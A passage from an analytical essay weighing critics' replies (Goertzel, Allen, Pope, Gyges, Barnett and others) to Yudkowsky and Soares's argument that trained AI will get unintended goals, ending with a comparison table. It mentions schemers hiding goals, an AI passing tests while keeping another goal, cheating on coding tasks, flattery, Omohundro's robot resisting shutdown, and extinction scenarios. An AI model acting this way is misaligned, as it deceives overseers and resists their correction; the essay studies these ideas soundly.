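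These results do not look like random draws from mind design space. Models trained by different teams on different kinds of bad advice moved towards the same recognizable villain, a character that presumably appeared many times in the human writing they had learned from. They did not acquire unrelated goals, such as counting sand grains. The errors reflect both the training signal and what the models had already learned.

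But a pattern that is clear afterwards may still be hard to foresee. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the first paper appeared found its result highly unexpected. The known cases are also a selected sample, because researchers notice an AI that talks like a villain or runs past a coin, whereas a schemer with an arbitrary goal would try not to be noticed. These cases are therefore good evidence about how ordinary errors arise but weaker evidence about hidden ones.

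### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares make their version of the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food, which supplied energy, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost none. Someone who knew only that selection favoured well-fed animals could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be related to its training in a similarly complicated way, and to be very unlikely to match ours.

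People like sucralose because it triggers a sense that evolved for sugar. This liking is a side effect of evolution's search, and it has a traceable cause even though it would have been hard to predict. The book's main analogy therefore fits the optimization-process reading.

The online supplement sounds more like a counting argument where it explains why an AI would steer towards anything other than what it was trained to steer towards. The heading of that answer is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." In the discussion below the essay by Belrose and Pope, the reader who raised CoinRun objects to this line. There were many ways to perform well in CoinRun too, yet a small change in the data produced the intended goal. The same reasoning would also seem to rule out many kinds of generalization that do occur. For example, language models follow instructions in other languages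 even when nearly all of their instruction training was in English.

A defender answered that well-performing networks that generalize badly vastly outweigh those that generalize as he would want, on any weighting he could think of that resembled a network's real preferences. This is the right kind of claim, because it is about volume, but he gave no measurement to support it.

The heading is true as a premise, and the example of the dog with two weights is enough to prove it. It explains why good performance doesn't guarantee the intended goal. But we can't use it to predict how often the goal will be wrong, because that depends on which of the many ways of performing well training tends to produce. A very capable AI raises a further worry that didn't arise in CoinRun. The game-playing AI didn't know it was being trained, so moving the coin exposed its mistake. An AI that understood what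 the developers were testing could fetch the coin wherever they put it and still keep its other goal.

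## Whether critics attacked a version the authors held

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, once held the title of Director of Research at Yudkowsky's institute. In 2010, people influenced by the institute left many comments on his blog saying that building an AI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) was his reply. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

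Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this conclusion. He therefore put one together from four premises that he had often heard or read:

1. A mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them.
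3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI was provably Friendly from the start, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel said he was quoting nobody. The premise of a random mind had already appeared in print, in the 2009 reply about the lottery ticket, so it was fair to attribute it to people around the institute. He called the premise "reasonably plausible" rather than attacking it, and objected much more to the claims about fragile values and hard takeoffs.

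Goertzel's objection to the last premise concerns how the AI is built. He thought the odds of a good outcome depended on many features of the AI, and that people would discover these features by experimenting with early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids. Builders who study what their search has produced can correct the search criterion. However, Goertzel also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would be unpredictable to some degree. He meant this as an objection to provable safety, but such unpredictability would also make robot maids a poorer guide to what their far more capable successors will do.

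Two years later Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, discussed the post with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel stood by the post and added that a member of the institute's staff had promised him a rigorous argument but never produced it. Muehlhauser replied that he also wished somebody had written up a formal argument for the institute's main positions. He neither endorsed nor rejected the random-mind version. Instead he offered his paper with Salamon, which Goertzel found mostly agreeable because it did not argue for the Scary Idea.

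Goertzel was less accurate about Omohundro. He said that the argument for the basic AI drives rested on evolutionary ideas and worked only if a population of AI systems competed for resources. Omohundro does discuss competition, but his chess robot has a reason to stay switched on even if it is the only AI in the world.

In October 2025 Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, and this time he did attack the random-draw version of the argument. He puts in quotation marks the claim that "a mind randomly chosen from mindspace would have probability near zero" of caring about humans, names no source, and offers it as an example of the arguments he used to hear. He answers that choosing a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult. He says people will instead create "mind children" from a very biased distribution, and that these will start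 with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

This is a good reply to the lottery ticket analogy but a poor one to the book, whose main argument is about training. A reader of the essay also pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to AI built with something like current techniques, so they do not treat beneficial AI as impossible, contrary to Goertzel's description. Goertzel doubts that large language models will lead to human-level AI and is building a different kind of system.

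A biased distribution can also favor AIs whose goals differ from human values. In the same essay, Goertzel warns against AI designs that pursue narrow goals, such as maximizing one company's profit or one military's success. These goals serve some humans but differ from human values. He therefore rejects the random-draw reading while giving examples of the directed-search reading.

### Builders start from what they have

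The philosopher Colin Allen had read Yudkowsky more closely in 2012, when the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* printed his reply to Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Allen (2012) describes the task as Yudkowsky does, as choosing a powerful enough optimization process and giving it an appropriate target, and does not mention random minds. He objects that this advice is correct but useless, like a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high".

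Yudkowsky observed that engineering, like evolution, explores only a tiny part of the space of designs. Allen adds that both are "historically-bound", because they modify inherited designs. Engineers choose a platform as well as a target, then test and refine. The risks may therefore depend on how an AI is developed. An AI that grows out of self-driving cars might go wrong differently from one that grows out of military robots.

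Allen's point rules out treating an AI's goals as an even draw from all possible goals. It is not an objection to the optimization-process reading, because the starting point of a search is one of the things that can pull it away from acceptable goals. The military robot is an obvious example. Allen was right that the chapter gave builders little help in choosing where to start, and he noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004.

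A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the random-sampling reading the "random potshot" version of the orthogonality argument and did not attribute it to any particular author. The commenter objected that treating all possibilities as equally likely is only one way to assign them probabilities, and an unrealistic one, because the people who build AI are trying to copy their own minds and are limited in what they can build.

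Another user replied that developers do not really build current AI systems, but grow them by a process they don't fully understand. On this view, developers steer the systems' outward behaviour and hope that the right kind of mind comes with it. This reply defends the pessimistic conclusion with a claim about how AI systems are made, which is what the disagreement should be about, rather than by defending the idea of a random draw.

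Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, examined the classic arguments, chiefly Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, in a talk and a long interview between 2018 and 2020. He too objected that we can infer little about the design engineers will arrive at from the share of possible designs that are dangerous. He also questioned whether builders would first make an AI highly capable and then give it a goal. Bostrom's hurried programmer does seem to work that way, so the objection applies to that example. It does not apply to the worry about neural networks, which acquire their abilities and whatever goals they have in the same training.

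### How much room the reachable minds have

Quintin Pope, later Belrose's co-author on counting arguments, wrote *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) in reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope puts the risk at around 5%. He quotes and answers the interview claim by claim, so readers can easily check which version of the argument he is attacking.

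In one passage Yudkowsky says that "the space of minds is VERY wide" and asks listeners to imagine a giant sphere with all the humans in one tiny corner. Pope calls this extremely misleading because real data with many dimensions hardly ever fill a sphere. They lie along thin, tangled strands with vast gaps in between, and he thinks the minds anyone could build soon are distributed the same way.

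As evidence, Pope cites researchers who joined models from separate training runs, and others who trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. He adds that most of the data for training powerful AI comes from human text. He concludes that future AI systems will resemble each other, and us, more than the size of the sphere suggests.

The passage Pope quotes describes how wide the space of possible minds is, without claiming that AIs are drawn from it at random. Yudkowsky had used the same picture since 2006 to argue that people can't predict an AI by imagining themselves in its place. Pope's reply weakens that argument, which depends on how far apart the reachable minds are, but it doesn't show that those minds are safe. Even forty yes-or-no settings allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and neither experiment measured goals.

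Pope also attacks the optimization-process reading, which Yudkowsky plainly holds in the interview, where he complains that if you optimize for one thing on the outside, you get "a different thing on the inside". Yudkowsky's main example is evolution, which Pope thinks tells us roughly nothing about AI training. Evolution could shape our values only indirectly, through our learning process and reward circuits, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Pope compares instilling values this way to landing a plane at a particular airport when you control only the shape of its body at takeoff. Gradient descent, he argues, adjusts an AI's values directly, and the AI will presumably have a concept of human values while this happens.

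Pope draws a practical lesson from ice cream, an example Yudkowsky uses much as the book uses sucralose. People come to want ice cream because inborn circuits reward them when they eat it, and without that reward they would not acquire the taste. So, as far as he can tell, the way to avoid a similar mistake with an AI is not to reward it for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

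These are good reasons not to use evolution as a forecast. But control over every weight did not prevent the dog from learning to care about the doormat. Pope's lesson also covers only actions that the AI has already tried. A child with a sweet tooth can ask for ice cream she has only heard described. Likewise, an AI with a slightly wrong goal could choose a harmful action for the first time because it expects the action to serve that goal, before the developers have had a chance to withhold the reward.

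Pope's most damaging criticism is of Yudkowsky's claim about which alignment tasks are hard. Yudkowsky says in the interview that he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with our basic notions of morality. He thinks the hard task is getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to the level of its cells without destroying the world as a side effect. This claim is about difficulty, not sampling. Pope answers that developers can instil a tendency in a model roughly to the extent that they have examples of it, and that they have an enormous number of examples of people acting on human values but none of people duplicating strawberries.

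If Pope is right, human-like goals are easier to build into trained systems than simple ones, the opposite of what Bostrom remarked. That would change which goals the search reaches first, so it bears directly on the optimization-process reading. The weakness in Pope's argument is that the training examples show only conduct, and an AI that wanted only approval could learn the same conduct from them.

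### The comparison with creationism

Gyges goes further than the other critics, claiming that a counting intuition is the core of MIRI's position "and always has been", and cites passages from 2008 to 2025 as evidence. Gyges concedes that the essay on mind design space never quite tells readers to worry about a random draw, and might be meant only to show what is possible.

The passage that Gyges finds "pretty conclusive" comes from Yudkowsky's 2013 summary in five theses. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, because it is unlikely to end up by chance with a preference for a diverse civilization of beings who lead interesting lives. So the critics did not invent the random mind. But Yudkowsky is describing what would follow if an AI's goals were random. The passage is a forecast only if we also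 assume that real goals will be random, or as good as random, and Gyges supplies that assumption on Yudkowsky's behalf.

Gyges also quotes the 2025 book, in which Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges says this is a term from probability theory that makes sense only for comparing the sizes of spaces, never for the worry that people will make mistakes. That claim is too strong, because the phrase can also describe the result of a mistake. For example, a letter with the wrong address on it is vanishingly unlikely to reach the right house, even in a village of ten houses.

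But the complaint has some merit. In the same sentence of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences "practically impossible to predict". Someone who can't tell which of three goals an AI will have can't be confident that it won't have a particular one, but could be almost certain if there were a million equally plausible goals. To get from "unpredictable" to "vanishingly unlikely", they therefore need either a great many candidate goals, with probability spread widely over them, or a known bias towards bad ones. If they mean the former, they are still counting, though only the goals that training might produce and not all possible minds.

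The comparison with creationism is a good objection to the random-draw reading. Biologists answer the creationist that selection tests whether a protein works, and that working proteins tend to resemble one another. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution did not have to find the second from scratch. The same answer explains why training can find capable AI systems among many useless ones. It would explain how training finds acceptable goals only if training tested for them as directly as selection tests a protein, which defenders of the small-target argument deny.

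Gyges also argues that developers search outward from systems they already have, that each new system resembles the one before, and that the data come overwhelmingly from humans. On this view, things can go very wrong only if researchers badly misjudge how big a step they have taken or how well they understand what they started with. Gyges grants that the search can miss, since training on something like pure mathematics may leave an AI with few human-friendly values, and some values about humans are bad for humans. The remaining dispute is about how often this will happen, and Gyges thinks a near-certain forecast is unjustified.

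A further criticism, from Gyges, counts against attributing the random-draw view to Yudkowsky. Gyges notes that Yudkowsky would rather have people genetically engineer more intelligent humans than build superintelligent AI, and asks why very clever engineered humans should be any safer or easier to understand. Perhaps they would not be, but if Yudkowsky regarded every powerful mind as a random draw from the whole space of possible minds, engineered humans ought to frighten him just as much as AI. He evidently thinks that how a mind is built affects its values, and that a process which starts with a human brain favours human values.

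### Cookies and cows

In November 2025, Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They accurately attribute to Yudkowsky and Soares an argument about training that rests on an analogy with evolution, and they quote it at length.

Barnett and his co-authors also found a passage that relies on counting goals. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly motives. They write that many goals could lead an AI to enjoy acting nice, and that "most possible goals related to role-playing" would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and his co-authors reply with the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most possible goals related to sharing cookies may not be generous either, and one of them is to poison everybody, but nobody takes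 that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

This is convincing as a reply to the count. But the colleague has an advantage over the chatbot, because we know from long experience what usually moves people to bake, and nobody has adjusted her brain thousands of times until she seemed generous. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the second reason for doubt when they say that developers trained the AI "over and over and over" until it said friendly things. That reason would hold even if most goals related to role-playing were harmless.

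The supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including flattery by ChatGPT, cheating on coding tasks by a Claude model and the Grok chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that all of these are distinctly human failings. They seem to be right, and the experiments on emergent misalignment also support their view. But an AI needn't be alien to have unacceptable goals. One reader commented below the essay that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also pose a high risk of disaster.

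Like Pope, they think that gradient descent has much finer control than natural selection, which works only through the genome. They compare training to an upbringing. Someone raised in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will reliably come to think so too. This holds for the cases the culture has talked about, but the same person may see nothing wrong with buying a neighbour's cow for 100 coins and selling it back a year later for 110, which is in effect a loan at 10% interest.

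They make a different charge in their essay's title, that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits any evidence. If a friendly chatbot is only acting and an unfriendly one shows its true drives, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. The optimization-process reading can avoid this problem. Someone who names the criterion and the untested cases can make a prediction that could fail, such as that an AI will make the error of running past a coin when the experimenters move it. Yudkowsky and Soares give up much of this advantage when they say that an AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict.

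### The straw-man charge

Defenders of the small-target argument have themselves described a random draw. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a lottery in 2009 and wrote of a random utility function in 2013. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes a comment by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. He asks why we should expect to hit the target "absent a specific reason to believe" that we will be sampling from an extremely tiny part of an "enormously broad space". (Belrose asked people to stop using the last phrase.) Miles speaks of sampling, but his condition allows that facts about how an AI is built might supply the specific reason.

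Much of Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the random draw, which Gyges calls its core. Without every sentence that mentions randomness or the size of mind design space, the argument would still include the AI that tiles the solar system with smiley faces, the tank story, natural selection and the list of ways in which builders can wipe out the human species. But no forecast follows from the map of possible minds without the material on how people build AI. The charge of building a straw man is therefore fair against critics who think refuting the draw refutes Yudkowsky's argument, but not against those who attack the draw as one thing defenders have said. Omohundro's chess robot example and Bostrom's claims about goals that are easy to install also survive the refutation.

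### The retreat charge

Critics make the opposite complaint, that defenders win people over with a bold claim and switch to a modest one under criticism. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after the medieval castles where people preferred to live in the courtyard (the bailey) but withdrew to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives the fullest version of the charge and distinguishes three claims. The motte is that high intelligence could in theory go with almost any motives. The inner bailey adds that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, which the writer finds plausible but thinks needs separate evidence. The outer bailey is that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, so a superintelligence with motives sampled from the enormous space of possible motives will almost certainly be incompatible with human life.

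The writer tried to find out how many members of the effective altruism community had confused these claims. In one poll, 14 of 16 people said that the orthogonality thesis implies no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both results are weak evidence because the samples were tiny, some people in the first poll may have taken "no relationship" to mean no strict logical connection, and an early comment on the second poll called the stronger answer clearly false. The writer guesses that between 20% and 80% of people familiar with the thesis misunderstand it, which is a suitably wide range.

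Published work shows more clearly how readers strengthened Bostrom's claims. A paper on resilient foods cites him for the statement that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". Bostrom argued only that almost any goal is possible, and he expected simple goals to be easier to build than human-like ones. The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario people associate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, writes that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Bostrom had written only that the first superintelligence "may" have a random or simple goal. The post's writer blames the language of the original papers but does not think Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead.

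Gyges brings the charge against Yudkowsky personally. Proving it would require one passage where he uses the random draw to persuade people and another where he answers an objection by saying he only meant to show what is possible. Gyges documents confident forecasts but cites no such answer. The nearest case is Yudkowsky's explanation to Christiano of what his 99% on Arbital meant. But the orthogonality thesis on that site was already a claim about existence, so he was not retreating from a stronger one.

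Defenders who answer Gyges or Goertzel by talking about training are not retreating to a more modest claim that is easier to defend. The optimization-process reading supports a forecast as alarming as the random draw does, and it needs at least as much evidence. In 2004, six years before Goertzel's post, Yudkowsky described the AI trained on smiles, so nobody invented this reading in response to critics.

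The retreat charge does hold against anyone who answers doubts about the likelihood of disaster by citing the orthogonality thesis, then defends the thesis only as a claim about what is possible. That defense leaves the doubts unanswered. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports several conversations that began this way.

| Critic | Version attacked | Support in the authors' texts | What survives against the optimization-process reading |
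|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2010 | Four premises, one of them a random mind, which he finds plausible | Good for the institute's circle; Yudkowsky used the lottery in 2009 | Experiments on early systems may let builders correct their aim |
| Goertzel, 2025 | A mind "randomly chosen from mindspace" | Some in older texts; not the book's main argument | Builders start with some human values, though also with narrow purposes |
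| Allen, 2012 | The choice of an optimization process and a target | Strong | The starting platform matters, and Yudkowsky says little about it |
| "Random potshot" commenter | An even chance of every mind | Attributed to no author | Builders' aims and limits shape the result, for better or worse |
| Garfinkel, 2018–2020 | Counts of possible designs; goals added after ability | Partial; Bostrom's hurried programmer adds a goal separately | Builders may not be able to separate ability from goals |
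| Pope, 2023 | The width of mind space; the analogy with evolution | Strong for both, but the width passage asserts no draw | Training has finer control than evolution and many examples of human values |
| Gyges | A random draw as the core of MIRI's case | Real but partial; the 2013 sentence is conditional | Small steps from known systems make near-certainty hard to justify |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Training will produce alien goals, as evolution did | Strong | Known failures look human, and the theory makes few predictions |
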